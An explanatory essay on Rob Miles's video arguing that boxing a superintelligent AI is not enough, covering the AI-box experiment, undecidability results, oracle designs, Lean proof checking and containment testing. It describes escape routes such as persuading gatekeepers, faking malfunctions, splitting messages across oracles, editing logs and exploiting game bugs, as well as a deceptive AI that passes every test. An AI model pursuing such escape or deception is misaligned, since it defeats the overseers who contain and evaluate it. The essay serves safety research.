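# Rob Miles's "AI? Just Sandbox it...": why he says containing a powerful AI is not enough

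## What did Rob Miles say about sandboxing a powerful AI?

"AI? Just Sandbox it..." is a 2017 video in which Rob Miles explains why he doubts that locking up a dangerous artificial intelligence would make it safe. It appeared on Computerphile, Sean Riley's YouTube channel about computers, which had nearly a million subscribers by that November, according to *Computerphile* (2017), a blog post by one of Riley's guests. Miles is a science communicator who specialises in AI safety, the effort to build AI systems that reliably do what people want without causing disasters. The notes to Clearer Thinking's podcast interview with him, *AI Safety and Solutions* (2021), mention his own YouTube channel, a podcast summarising each week's research, and his work helping research institutes explain their work.

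TheTVDB's *Computerphile* episode list dates the video to June 23, 2017. Miles had started a series on AI safety for the channel in February, with one episode on why an AI might not want its code fixed and another on why an off switch is harder to build than it sounds. Viewers had replied with solutions, and he answers them in the June video.

Programmers already use sandboxes every day. *Sandbox*, from the US standards agency NIST, defines one as a system that lets an untrusted application run in a highly controlled environment, with only the permissions it needs and usually without access to the file system or the network. Its example is the Java applet, a small program that a web page could run inside the browser. The sandbox was supposed to contain any damage from a malicious applet. Sandboxing a dangerous AI would mean running it under the same kind of restrictions.

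AI safety writers call sandboxing "boxing" or "containment". It means keeping an AI safe by restricting what it can reach and affect, whatever it wants. Bloom and Multicore write in *AI Boxing (Containment)* that the box cuts the AI off from the world except for limited communication with a human. The discussion site EA Forum classes boxing as a "capability control method", meaning that it limits what the AI can do without changing its goals. Alignment instead means making the AI's goals agree with what people want, so that nobody has to hold it back by force.

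Miles's argument needs a few more terms. A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly every mental task. A channel is any route by which a contained AI can affect the world, including answers that people read and act on. *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, from If Anyone Builds It, gives the example of asking an AI to invent a new technology, which is a very wide channel even if the AI only produces text. A gatekeeper is the person or mechanism that decides which of the AI's outputs or requests get through.

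### The viewers' quick fixes

VoiceTube, a site for language learners, has an automatic transcript of the video. The transcript is garbled in places and doesn't mark who is speaking, but the main argument is easy to follow. The interviewer begins by bringing up comments on Miles's earlier videos from people who would "just simply do this", such as changing one bit of code or one value.

Miles is friendly towards people who think they have a solution, but he doubts they will succeed. He tells them that either they are far cleverer than everyone who has worked on the problem so far, or they are missing something. The field wants newcomers, but "the problem is not a lack of ideas", only of good ones. He would love to see a stranger solve it in a YouTube comment, partly because researchers would then have to work out how to cite it. But a researcher gets a million such proposals, and if only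 one is any good and finding it means reading all the others, even that one isn't worth the time. So he advises people to read the existing papers, write the idea up properly, show at the start that they know the earlier work, and send it to a researcher. Most will discover their mistake during the reading, which he thinks is still time well spent.

Miles then distinguishes quite hard problems, which people can see are hard, from really hard ones, which people immediately but wrongly think they have solved. That mistake leaves them worse off than when they knew they were unsure. He puts AI safety in the second group, which explains why he bothered to answer the sandboxing suggestion. Sandboxing is a good candidate for the kind of wrong answer he means, because it is simple, comes from a respectable part of computer science, and works well on the programs people normally use it for.

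Before discussing sandboxing, Miles says that building an agent to be safe from the ground up looks easier than taking a system that works but isn't safe and fixing it afterwards. Machine learning systems are close to black boxes, because nobody can easily tell what a given part does or how it works. That makes them hard to fix later, and he doubts that this approach will be fruitful. The conversation turns to *Star Wars*, where droids wear restraining bolts and R2-D2 talks someone into taking his off. Miles thinks people should not count on that kind of bolt.

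### The argument in six steps

Miles talks through the argument quickly and doesn't number anything. Laid out in order, it runs as follows.

1. Constraining an AI means outwitting it. Whoever builds the box has to have thought of every way out before the AI finds one.
2. Nobody can rely on outwitting a superintelligence. Miles treats this as close to a matter of definition, and calls the attempt "not a winning strategy".
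3. The AI "only has to get out once", while the box has to hold every time.
4. Suppose the box does hold. Its owners now have a superintelligence that they can't use for anything, and a properly contained AI "may as well just be a rock".
5. So the AI has to be allowed to do things, and since nobody knows whether it wants what people want, somebody has to approve them. The AI says what it would like to do, and a gatekeeper decides.
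6. The gatekeeper can't do this job reliably. "How the hell are we supposed to know?" Miles asks, if the AI is cleverer than the people judging it. It might also have a long-term plan made up of actions that each look harmless when the gatekeeper approves them.

The first step assumes that the AI is trying to get out, which Miles doesn't defend in the video. He addresses this four years later in the Clearer Thinking interview. Most software has bugs that never matter because they are so unlikely to be triggered. Security engineers can't rely on that, since they face an adversary who is searching for the one input that breaks the system. Miles thinks builders of advanced AI should assume that the AI itself is such an adversary, even when they feel fairly confident that its goals are good.

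Miles expects a powerful AI to be an adversary because of instrumental convergence, the idea that some intermediate goals are useful for almost any final goal. An AI can't achieve anything once it is switched off, so an AI pursuing nearly any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off. For similar reasons, it has a reason to gather resources and widen its freedom of action. Miles adds that this depends on how general the system is. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that plays the board game Go far better than any human, can't resist being unplugged, because it reasons only about the board and pulling the plug is not a Go move. A system that reasons about the world at large can plan around the plug or the walls of its sandbox. The argument assumes that AI systems are agents pursuing goals, so someone who rejects that assumption can reject the argument at step one.

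People sometimes overstate step two. Miles says only that nobody can *rely* on outwitting a superintelligence, which allows that people might get lucky or succeed for a while. The step also doesn't cover how well a sandbox would hold a system that is only as clever as its keepers, or somewhat less clever.

He gives no numbers for step three, but a simple example shows how the asymmetry builds up. If a box has a 99.9% chance of holding on any given day, and the days are independent, the chance that it holds for a thousand days in a row is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%. Real escape attempts wouldn't be independent, and an AI that learned from its failures would presumably become more likely to escape over time. The calculation also assumes that one escape is final. That seems fair for a superintelligence, but it is much less obvious for a weaker system, whose operators might catch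 it and shut it down.

In step four, Miles grants that "maybe we could even build a box that could successfully contain it", so his argument no longer depends on the claim that the AI will break out. Even a viewer who fully trusts sandboxing software still has to say what the AI inside is for. Any use of it involves opening a channel, and safety then depends on the gatekeeper. Like the builder of the box in step two, the gatekeeper is trying to see through something cleverer than they are.

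This resembles what Miles said about YouTube comments. A filter is useful only if whoever runs it can tell the good from the bad with reasonable effort, and he thinks researchers can't do that even with proposals from ordinary humans. The effort required is a separate problem from reliability, and he raises it in the 2021 interview when discussing a person who scores everything a cleaning robot does. He says anyone who has to follow the robot around all day might as well do the cleaning. A gatekeeper who must fully understand every request before approving it would be in much the same position.

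In the interview, Miles is sceptical about leaving approval to a second AI that watches the first. If the watcher is as general as the AI it watches, nobody knows whether the watcher is safe either. If it is narrower, he expects the general system to get around it by acting in areas it doesn't understand. He is more hopeful about having two AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge, because the judge then only has to look at the point in dispute.

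Step six of the argument is about what a human gatekeeper can reliably judge. It might not apply to a gatekeeper who receives only answers that are easy to check, and nothing in the video excludes that possibility. People often sum up the argument as "any channel can be exploited", but that sentence is not in the transcript and claims more than Miles does. It would rule out every arrangement in which an AI communicates with anyone, however narrow the channel and however checkable the answers.

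### What he concedes

Miles uses the word "idiotic" for building an unsafe AI "and then trying to control it against its will". He says it is sensible to have some controls and ways of limiting what a system can do, but he objects to making safety depend on them. He would much rather have "a system that doesn't want to do bad things" than try to contain one that does.

He also concedes that making a tool safer often makes it less effective. With any tool, he says, more power brings more danger, and one way to reduce the danger is to make the tool less powerful, flexible or versatile. Designers can trade some effectiveness for some safety, or the reverse. This is in slight tension with his rock example, because a perfectly sealed AI, completely safe but useless, is only one extreme of that trade, and by his own account there are many positions in between. Steps five and six are his reasons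 for thinking that those positions are a poor choice when the AI is a superintelligence, but they are weaker reasons when it isn't one.

In the 2021 Clearer Thinking interview, he also said that a developer who gives up capability for safety can't stop a less careful developer from building the more capable version. He thought a safe system that only answers questions won't help much if an unsafe one is acting freely elsewhere. His view of boxing had hardly changed. Restricting an AI to typing text to a human "doesn't buy you as much safety as you might think", because only the operator then stands between a misaligned AI and whatever it wants, and "human beings are not secure systems". Starting with an unsafe system and looking for a way to contain it still seemed to him "like a non-starter", but he thought it should be possible to make a system that is safe from the beginning and doesn't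 need containing.

### The later answer from AISafety.info

In the same interview, Miles describes Stampy, a bot he later used to deal with YouTube comments. It collected viewers' questions and passed them to volunteers, who wrote replies and voted on which were good enough for the bot to post. A larger project took the same name. *Stampy's AI Safety Info soft launch* introduces it as an interactive FAQ about existential risk from AI, started by Miles and partly written by paid editors, with 280 answers live at the time. According to *What is this site about?* on the project's site, AISafety.info, the content is meant to reflect the views of AI safety researchers in general. The site's answer on boxing is therefore better evidence of what his team thought a newcomer should hear than of Miles's personal opinion.

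AISafety.info's *Why can't we just "put the AI in a box"* is much milder in tone than the video, which uses the word "idiotic". It grants that there is "nothing intrinsically wrong with this procedure" and that an AI in a secure software environment is safer than one roaming free, but says this might not be safe enough. This fits with what Miles said in 2017 about sensible limits.

The reasons overlap less. The answer on the site is almost entirely about escape. Humans break out of jail or run drug empires from inside it, and secure software is hard to write. A powerful AI might learn how its hardware works and manipulate bits to send radio signals, or it might fake a malfunction and then try to influence the engineers who inspect the code. Finally, people in experiments have talked others into letting them out of the box. This is apparently a reference to the AI-box experiment, a role-playing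 game devised by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky.

These examples make the first three steps more concrete, although the radio signals are a conjecture and the prisoners are an analogy. The AISafety.info answer omits the rock, so a reader who knew only that answer could reasonably conclude that a strong enough box would solve the problem. Miles spends half of his argument in the video denying this.

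## Could people keep in an AI that is cleverer than they are?

The first three steps of Miles's argument, which end with an AI that has to get out only once, are older than his video. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) called confining superhuman machines "intrinsically impractical". He was answering Eric Drexler, a theorist of nanotechnology, who agreed that such machines were coming and posed a threat, but thought that people could hold them behind rules or physical barriers, examine their results and use them safely.

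Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked in their own house, with only limited data access to masters outside who thought a million times more slowly than they did. He had little doubt that within a few years, as the prisoner experienced time, the prisoner could devise "helpful advice" that would incidentally set it free. At that speed, a year of thought for the prisoner takes about 32 seconds outside. If a master sleeps for eight hours before answering a proposal, the prisoner has about 900 years to prepare the next one.

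Vinge's prisoner thinks faster than its masters but no more deeply. He called this "weak superhumanity" and expected strong superhumanity to involve more than speed, since a dog's mind running at high speed for a thousand years might never reach a human insight. So he chose a fairly easy case for the masters and still expected the prisoner to escape. But extra time doesn't supply missing information. A prisoner that has never seen the lock may not be able to work out its design by thinking for longer, and it can learn from its masters' reactions only as fast as they react. Vinge mostly relies on the reader to find the escape plausible.

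### The AI-box experiment

In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky made a bet based on the same intuition. People kept telling him they would refuse to release a boxed AI, whatever it typed. He replied that an AI well beyond human ability could use a text-only terminal to persuade a person to release it, because "Humans are not secure". Miles used almost the same phrase in his 2021 interview.

Yudkowsky offered to play the AI himself while the doubter played the gatekeeper, in a private text chat lasting at least two hours. The gatekeeper could resolve in advance, as firmly as they liked, not to let him out, and he would pay them if they kept him in. He played Nathan Russell for $10 in March 2002 and David McFadzean for $20 in July, and both let him out. The second game lasted about four hours, according to Yudkowsky (2002), in *Re: AI-Box Experiments*.

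The players agreed beforehand on only two rules, the minimum time and secrecy. Yudkowsky wrote a fuller protocol after the second game, and he says he had voluntarily followed the AI's half of it in both games. Under that protocol, the AI player can't offer the gatekeeper real money or favours, and wins only if the gatekeeper knowingly decides to release it. Tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words doesn't count, nor does getting them to accept a blueprint that a real AI could use to escape. The gatekeeper has to keep talking but may resist by any means, including stepping out of character.

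These rules make the game harder for the AI player than a real escape would be, and the AI player is only human. Other rules help the AI player. A single gatekeeper decides alone whether to open the box, and the AI player dictates the results of any test the gatekeeper runs. Yudkowsky listed a committee of gatekeepers as a possible variant and left it to others to try.

The secrecy rule lets the players reveal only the outcome. Yudkowsky's reason was that sceptics who knew what had worked would say it would never have worked on them. But the rule also prevents outsiders from telling how hard the gatekeepers were trying. Hal Finney, a correspondent on the same mailing list, raised this straight away. He asked what the gatekeepers had imagined would happen if they gave in, and suggested that third parties question them in public before the next game. Yudkowsky liked the idea, and also described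 the results as "strictly anecdotal evidence".

Yudkowsky later played three more games, after people began offering him stakes of thousands of dollars. He won the first, lost the next two and then stopped, having been released in three of his five games overall. The third gatekeeper to release him said afterwards that he had not cared about the money, and doubted that Yudkowsky could beat anyone with a real reason to win.

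Five games with volunteers can't establish a success rate. Even if the volunteers had been a random sample, three wins in five would fit any true rate between roughly 15% and 95%. The wins still count against the confident claim that Yudkowsky set out to test. Two people who couldn't imagine anything that would persuade them were persuaded on the same day by a human, so a gatekeeper's certainty is poor evidence that they will stay firm. But the two losses suggest that a person with enough at stake can refuse a clever human for an evening. We can only guess how far either result applies to a superintelligence.

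### What the halting problem rules out

Some computer scientists have looked for a proof instead. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) argued in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* that containment is impossible because of limits in computing. Their argument starts from the halting problem, which is to determine whether a program will eventually stop or run for ever. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can do this correctly for every program and input.

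Suppose that somebody had a perfect harm test, a program that always finishes and correctly reports whether any given program would harm people. Alfonseca and colleagues derive a contradiction from it:

1. Take any program T, and ask whether it ever stops.
2. Write a second program that runs T in isolation and, if T stops, does something harmful.
3. The second program does harm exactly when T stops.
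4. So the harm test, applied to the second program, would reveal whether T stops. No program can do that for every T, so the perfect harm test doesn't exist.

To apply this to AI, they assume that a superintelligence can run any program, on input as complicated as the state of the world. They conclude that no single algorithm can solve every instance of the containment problem. The journal version, *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), adds the important qualification that approximate checks remain possible, with an error rate that is "arbitrarily small, yet positive". The publicity was less careful. The Max Planck Society, for example, used the title *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*.

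The usual reply is that the theorem covers arbitrary programs, while engineers need to know about a particular one. In *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge compares this with mathematics, where no procedure can settle every statement but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. Similarly, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is perfectly predictable. CSER also rejects the assumption that a superintelligence must run arbitrary subroutines. Engineers could in principle build an AI that doesn't, and surpassing humans at the tasks they routinely face doesn't seem to require it. CSER grants that a complex program may still be very hard to predict in practice.

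Another gap between the theorem and Miles's argument is that the theorem rules out only a perfect filter, one that stops everything harmful and allows everything harmless. Alfonseca and colleagues call a machine containable only if some strategy blocks it when it would do harm "and allows it otherwise". The proof depends on the second half of that definition, so it doesn't rule out a box that blocks everything, which would let no harm through. The result is therefore compatible with Miles's concession that somebody might build a box that holds.

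Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, makes the same point about a gatekeeper who reads an AI's code before running it. Watching a program will eventually expose any forbidden act it commits, but no set of mechanically checkable rules can clear all the safe programs. One of his examples searches the even numbers for one that is not the sum of two primes, and opens a safe if it finds one. That program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which was an open problem when he wrote. A cautious gatekeeper can refuse this program and any other that comes without a proof of safety. This shuts out some harmless programs, but it doesn't let a harmful one through if the rules correctly define harm.

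Pérez-Acle also ran simulations on 2.2 million random programs and found that the obstruction is "adversarial rather than typical". This offers only limited reassurance about boxing, because Miles expects the AI to be an adversary, and an AI trying to fool its checker would look for programs that the checker handles badly.

Others would build safety into the AI from the start. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) accept that no general test exists, but show how to assemble AIs from components with proven properties so that the whole keeps those properties. They also describe a filter for any model that is certain to stop, in which a "judge function" checks each output and replaces a bad one with an acceptable dummy output. They say the main difficulty is defining the judge. Miles's gatekeeper presents the same difficulty, because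 it has to know which actions people would want.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, objects that a proof about a fixed system no longer applies once the system rewrites itself. He shows that no algorithm can determine in general whether a system will remain safe after its next modification. But this is again a theorem about every possible case, so CSER's reply seems to work here too. Designers could forbid any modification that lacks its own proof. That would make the system less flexible, and Gumbau Mezquita thinks it would no longer be general.

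### Does the cleverer side always win?

Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, quotes Yudkowsky's distinction between two uses of the word "impossible". It can refer to a mathematical proof from stated axioms, or it can mean "I can't see any way to do that." Miles's second step is a claim of the second kind, although his phrase "by definition" makes it sound like the first.

The definition doesn't support that much, because the result of a contest also depends on each side's starting position. A careful child can draw at noughts and crosses against any opponent, because the game is small enough to know completely. Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human, can start without its queen and still beat an ordinary amateur. If it also starts without both rooks, the amateur will usually win.

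Some critics of AI risk arguments have generalised this. An AI needs some level of capability to break out, and each added constraint raises that level. If the builders can raise it well above what early systems can do, those systems will probably stay in, even if a later one wouldn't. Anyone who denies this has to believe that the chance of a breakout stays high however many constraints the builders add. Defeating three or four proposed safeguards in a row doesn't show that the fifth is as easy to defeat as the first, though people who watch someone do it often assume that the chance stays high.

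The objection is good against "by definition" but weaker against the claim that people can't *rely* on winning. In chess, both players see the whole board and know every legal move, so the amateur knows how much Stockfish has given up. The builders of a box have no complete list of the AI's possible moves, so they could have an overwhelming advantage without being able to tell. They would need to know every weakness in the software, the hardware and the staff before the AI found one. AISafety.info's conjecture about an AI that makes its own hardware send radio signals is a useful example, whether or not the trick would work, because a builder might never have thought to forbid it.

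Mathematical proof can reduce the unknowns. CSER mentions that researchers have verified that an operating system correctly implements its design. Even a very intelligent attacker can't exploit a flaw that doesn't exist. However, such a proof holds only if the hardware behaves as the proof assumes, and it doesn't cover the people who control the box. The case for boxing is therefore strongest when the box is simple, the AI is not much cleverer than its keepers, and its abilities aren't growing quickly. If a system could become much more capable in a few days, a safety margin that looked ample at the start might disappear before anyone measured it again.

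### Getting out only once

Miles's third step would matter even if the guards were very good. The sum for a box that holds on 99.9% of days works for a gatekeeper too. If each of 1,000 harmful requests has a 0.1% chance of slipping through, the chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 0.63, or 63%.

To bring the total down to 1%, the gatekeeper would have to miss only about one harmful request in 100,000. Alfonseca and colleagues allow an "arbitrarily small" error rate, but the more attempts a system makes, the smaller that rate has to be, and a fast system could make an enormous number of attempts.

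The calculation holds only if all 1,000 requests are harmful and their chances of getting past the gatekeeper are independent. If only ten are harmful, the risk is about 1%. If the requests all test the same possible blind spot, and there is a 0.1% chance that the gatekeeper has it, the total risk stays at 0.1% however often the AI asks.

Two separate gatekeepers would help a great deal if their mistakes were unrelated. If each missed 0.1% of harmful requests, both would miss the same one only one time in a million, and the risk of letting any through over 1,000 harmful requests would fall to about 0.1%. But two people with the same training, reading the same persuasive message, will probably tend to make the same mistakes.

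Like the daily version, the calculation assumes that one success is final. Yampolskiy believes this is true of the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and writes that for existential impacts "there is no such thing as partial safety." He accepts that people may get several tries at easier versions.

Finally, the sum assumes that the AI can fail 999 times without consequences. Suppose instead that the guards recognise half of the blocked attempts as escape attempts, and shut the system down for good the first time they do. Each attempt is then about 500 times more likely to get the AI caught than to get it out, so its chance of ever escaping is only about 0.2%, however many attempts it plans. A superintelligence would presumably understand this as well as its guards do, and would wait until it had an attempt with much better odds than one in a thousand.

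## Can an AI be useful while it stays in a box?

In his fourth step, Miles allows that the box may never leak. But its owners built the AI because they wanted something from it, and if they act on anything that comes out of the box, the AI has affected the world.

Philosophers were already discussing this dilemma by 2010. One idea was to raise AI systems inside a simulated world whose laws offered no way out, and to watch them until it was clear whether they were benign. But watching them lets information out, because whatever the observers learn changes what they think and do. An unobserved simulation would avoid this problem, but there would be no reason to run it. The idea also required keeping information about the outside world from getting in, since an AI that understood human psychology could choose what its observers saw. Today's language models don't meet that condition, because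 they learn from an enormous amount of human writing.

A popular compromise is an oracle, an AI that acts on the world only by answering questions. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) reviewed ways to control one in *Thinking inside the box*. They wanted physical limits on what any oracle can reach, but didn't think those limits were enough to make it safe. They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI and would still be potentially dangerous.

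Yudkowsky and Nate Soares go further on If Anyone Builds It, the website for their 2025 book. They imagine that the AI may talk to only one person, Alice, and that its owners hope to get some miraculous technology through her. Alice becomes the AI's arms and legs, and will almost certainly have to do many things she doesn't understand, because she is helping to build something that no human could build alone. They complain that people often mistake this for a claim about manipulation. Even if nothing could talk Alice into opening the box, she might still build a harmful machine because she can't tell what it does.

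An honest oracle could cause trouble too. In the older post *Dreams of Friendliness*, Yudkowsky asks whether an oracle thinks about the consequences of its answers and cares about them as the questioner does. Someone who asks for a cheap pesticide might get a correct recipe with no warning that it pollutes groundwater, because the question didn't mention groundwater.

Escape has had much more attention than any of this. One researcher complained in an online discussion that the main papers on oracles covered only whether people could contain the AI, which left the impression that containment would be enough. In informal arguments, someone would suggest boxing, someone else would reply that you can't box an AI cleverer than you, and the conversation would turn to whether intelligence is magic and how far to trust the AI-box experiment. Another participant answered that everyone doing useful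 work on oracles knew containment wasn't enough. This participant said it would be disastrous to let several organisations run oracles for long, and that the research was about what one group could achieve if it had the only oracle for six months or so. Researchers, the participant added, avoided saying so in public because it sounds like a request to let them run the universe. The complaint still seems fair, since newcomers can only learn from what researchers publish.

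Yudkowsky and Soares claim that the owners lose the safety of containment as soon as they let the AI affect the world. This is plausible for Alice and her machine, but much less so for an AI that is only allowed to answer yes or no.

### Choosing from a list

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, tried to design oracles that would be safe and useful under pessimistic assumptions. They assume the box is perfect, but the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and would rather escape than do anything else. They also assume it could write at least one answer that would eventually lead to its release. Such an oracle will write that answer if it is free to write anything.

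Their "low-bandwidth" oracle can't, because people decide in advance what it may say:

1. People draw up a list of answers, leaving out any that might lead to the oracle's release.
2. The oracle picks one.
3. People act on the answer and see how things turn out.
4. The oracle gets a reward that depends on how good its answer was, and the episode ends.

For example, the list might contain companies, and the question might be whose shares will do best over the next week. The reward could then range from 1 for naming the best performer to 0 for naming the worst.

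A choice among N options carries at most log₂ N bits of information, so choosing from a list of 1,024 companies lets the oracle convey at most log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits. A 2,000-character page of text, stored at 8 bits per character, can carry up to 16,000 bits. One person could read all 1,024 company names in an afternoon, but nobody could check all 2^16,000 possible pages beforehand. An oracle that can only answer with company names also can't make much of a case for its release.

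The number of bits measures how much choice the oracle has, not how much harm it can do. One bit is enough to cause serious harm if the question is whether to launch a missile. Whoever writes the list has to consider both whether the words are harmless and what people will do after each answer.

Armstrong and O'Rourke share Miles's worry about a long-term plan made up of steps that each look innocent, so they require the oracle to optimize only for the reward for its next answer. Otherwise it could spread a dangerous message over many safe answers. At 10 bits each, 1,600 answers carry as much information as the page of text.

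Using several oracles doesn't remove the problem. Suppose people trust messages of up to 5 bits but have a question with 1,024 possible answers. They could ask one oracle for the first 5 bits and another for the last 5. This is fine if they can check the first half, reward the first oracle and shut it down before they start the second. But if they can only check the two halves together, each oracle could supply half of a message that gets both oracles released.

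This kind of oracle is best at choosing among options that people already have. It could even help with subtle choices, such as which research project to fund. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest funding the oracle's choice along with another project picked at random, and rewarding the oracle for how much better its choice does. It is poorly suited to predictions that can make themselves true, as when investors buy a share because the oracle named it. It also can't invent anything, so it could pick out a cure for cancer only if the cure were already on the list. Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016), in *The AGI Containment Problem*, agree that limiting an AI to a few multiple-choice questions would stop it from talking its way out, but say that this would severely reduce its usefulness.

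### Rewarding answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the "counterfactual" oracle, can write answers of any length. They try to take away its reason for influencing the reader:

1. People ask for a quantity F that an automatic system can measure later, such as a company's share price in three months. The oracle gives an answer, o.
2. Occasionally, at random, the system hides the answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this an erasure.
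3. If there is no erasure, the oracle gets zero reward and shuts down. Only then do people read the answer.
4. If there is an erasure, nobody ever reads the answer. The automatic system waits for the true value of F and rewards the oracle for accuracy.

One suitable reward is −(F − o)², which is higher the closer the answer is to the truth. When there is an erasure, the average reward is

−(variance of F) − (average of F − o)².

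The oracle can't change the variance, because an answer that nobody reads has no effect on F. It can make the second term zero by answering with the value of F it expects on average. When people do read the answer, the reward is zero whatever the oracle wrote, so it gains nothing by manipulating them. This holds as long as it can't manipulate the automatic system either.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tried the idea on a very small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. If people saw a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the predicted figure. A company that would have made 6 made 7.8 if the network publicly predicted 6. The network's error fell to zero for hidden predictions but not for published ones. The correct public prediction for that company was 10.5, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. Training did not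 push the network toward that figure, because its reward came only from hidden predictions.

The oracle therefore describes a world in which nobody has read its answer. This works for predicting the weather, which forecasts don't affect, and for warning what will happen if people do nothing. It is less useful for judging a new medical treatment, because somebody has to test the treatment even when an erasure hides the oracle's assessment. A blueprint for a new machine would be harder still, because the automatic system would need to judge the machine without anyone seeing the design.

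The owners also have to go without an answer whenever an erasure happens, however urgent the question. If they asked a second oracle instead, the first might predict a world in which people had read the second one's answer.

Boxing is supposed to keep an AI safe whatever its goals are, and the counterfactual oracle doesn't meet that standard. It is safe only if it pursues the reward its designers chose and doesn't care what happens after the episode ends. If training has given it some other goal, its long answers are as dangerous as any other AI's. The design therefore needs some alignment, though much less than an AI would need to share human values. Limiting the oracle to a short list of vetted answers comes closer to the standard, at least for a single question, because the limit applies whatever the oracle's goals are.

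### Letting a computer check the answer

Miles asked how people can know whether to approve what a cleverer AI proposes. In mathematics, they can sometimes know even when they can't follow the AI's reasoning. A proof assistant such as Lean is a program that checks every logical step of a proof written in its own language. It applies the same rules whoever wrote the proof, so it can check proofs from an untrusted AI that is far more capable than it is.

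Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave an example in September 2026. Its *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how dozens of Claude agents took 11 days to write a complete Lean proof of the theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995, and Claude followed a simplified version of it. The Lean proof has 13 million lines and uses 29,500 intermediate theorems. When Wiles first presented a proof in 1993, experts spent two months checking it before one of them found a critical gap. Because Lean checks proofs automatically, nobody has to read Claude's 13 million lines to know that they contain no such gap.

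People do have to check that the computer proved the right theorem. Anthropic used a separate tool to confirm that the theorem's statement matched the one in Mathlib, the main community library of Lean mathematics. The proof assumes only Lean's three standard axioms. Kevin Buzzard, an Imperial College London mathematician who was formalising a different proof of the theorem, congratulated Anthropic in Xena's *FLT* (2026) and noted that this was the last theorem on a famous list of 100 formalisation challenges.

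The same method could work with a boxed AI. People would choose a statement, the AI would write a proof, and Lean would check whether it was valid. People could then delete the proof without reading it. The checker would reduce thirteen million lines to a single bit, making this a low-bandwidth oracle whose answers nobody has to take on trust. A hostile AI might still attack the checker, so the checker would need its own sandbox. Babcock and colleagues point out a similar danger with images, which could exploit flaws in the software that processes them.

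Mathematicians would probably dislike this arrangement, because they want to know why a theorem is true. Anthropic published the whole proof with a written walk-through, and doesn't think formal proofs should replace proofs that people can understand. But letting people read a boxed AI's explanation gives the AI a much wider channel to them than the single bit does.

Claude worked under very different conditions. Its agents collaborated on a platform called Prove2Me, and a researcher gave them occasional instructions. The Fermat proof is good evidence that people can rely on work they couldn't check by hand, but it provides very little evidence about whether a box would contain a powerful AI.

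A true theorem can also be dangerous. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, a family of encryption methods designed to withstand quantum computers. *Anthropic's Claude Found a Theoretical Crack in Post-Quantum Encryption* (Faisal, 2026) reports that an internal version of Claude found the results and that AI models wrote Lean proofs of 132 main theorems. The most prominent result is a new quantum attack on some of these methods.

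Lean can confirm the mathematics behind an attack, but not whether the attack should be published. Anthropic had sent the results two weeks earlier to several cryptographers, who assessed the danger. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) reports that the attack currently needs vastly more computation against the US standards than older attacks do. Even against the weakest settings, it would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations. The cryptographers expect the attack to improve, but don't know whether the improvements will reduce the computation needed to break the standards. They also used AI models to help optimise the attack and estimate how much computation it needs, so these human gatekeepers were already relying on AI for part of the assessment.

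The statement of a new theorem is also harder to check. Number 10's *AI Math Breakthroughs and the Reality of Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) warns that a correct formal proof doesn't establish every claim in the published papers. Fermat's theorem is short to state, and Mathlib already had a trusted version of the statement. With a new result, somebody has to read the formal definitions and decide whether they match the paper's English.

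Proof checking works for software as well as pure mathematics, if people can state exactly what the software should do. Even then, a program could provably sort a list of names and also send a copy to a stranger, unless the specification rules that out. And nobody knows how to write "this drug is safe" in Lean. So Yudkowsky and Soares are wrong about problems whose answers are hard to find and easy to check, including some very valuable ones, as long as people choose the problems carefully. But their argument remains strong for most of the miraculous technologies they have in mind, which fall outside this group.

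### Testing the AI before letting it out

Researchers could also use the box to study how an AI behaves before deciding what to allow it to do. That would make a sealed AI more interesting than Miles's rock, even if it did no useful work. Babcock and colleagues make this case for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can handle roughly the full range of tasks people can. They think a container could make testing such a system less risky, even if it wouldn't hold a superintelligence forever.

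One example is an AI that plays *Super Mario Brothers* for the highest possible score. Human players have already found bugs that let them run their own code inside the game. Even without disliking anyone, an AI might use these bugs to reach the largest score the game can store, 2,147,483,647, and then break into the computer running the game to get a higher one.

A container for such tests has to protect the evidence as well as keep the AI in. Disconnecting the computer from the internet doesn't stop the AI from altering the log files that researchers use to judge it. Babcock and colleagues therefore want logs that the AI can't edit, tripwires that shut it down if it explores where it shouldn't, and a way to restore the hardware completely after each test. They found no software that did all of this, but thought people could build it mostly from existing techniques.

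They also recognised that testing can be a burden. They called containment "light" if it is about as much trouble as using a software library, and "heavy" if it severely hinders the AI's performance, development or usefulness. Most earlier proposals were heavy, and they doubted that competitive AI projects would adopt them. They thought light containment was enough for the AI of 2016, but didn't expect it to be enough for an AI that could improve itself.

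The main difficulty is that an AI may know when people are testing it. Babcock and colleagues expect an AGI that knows this to want to pass, even if it lacks the property the test is meant to detect. Suppose researchers think an AI is equally likely to be well-meaning or deceptive, and a well-meaning AI always passes. If a deceptive one recognises every test and behaves well, it always passes too, so the researchers should still think the two equally likely however many tests they run.

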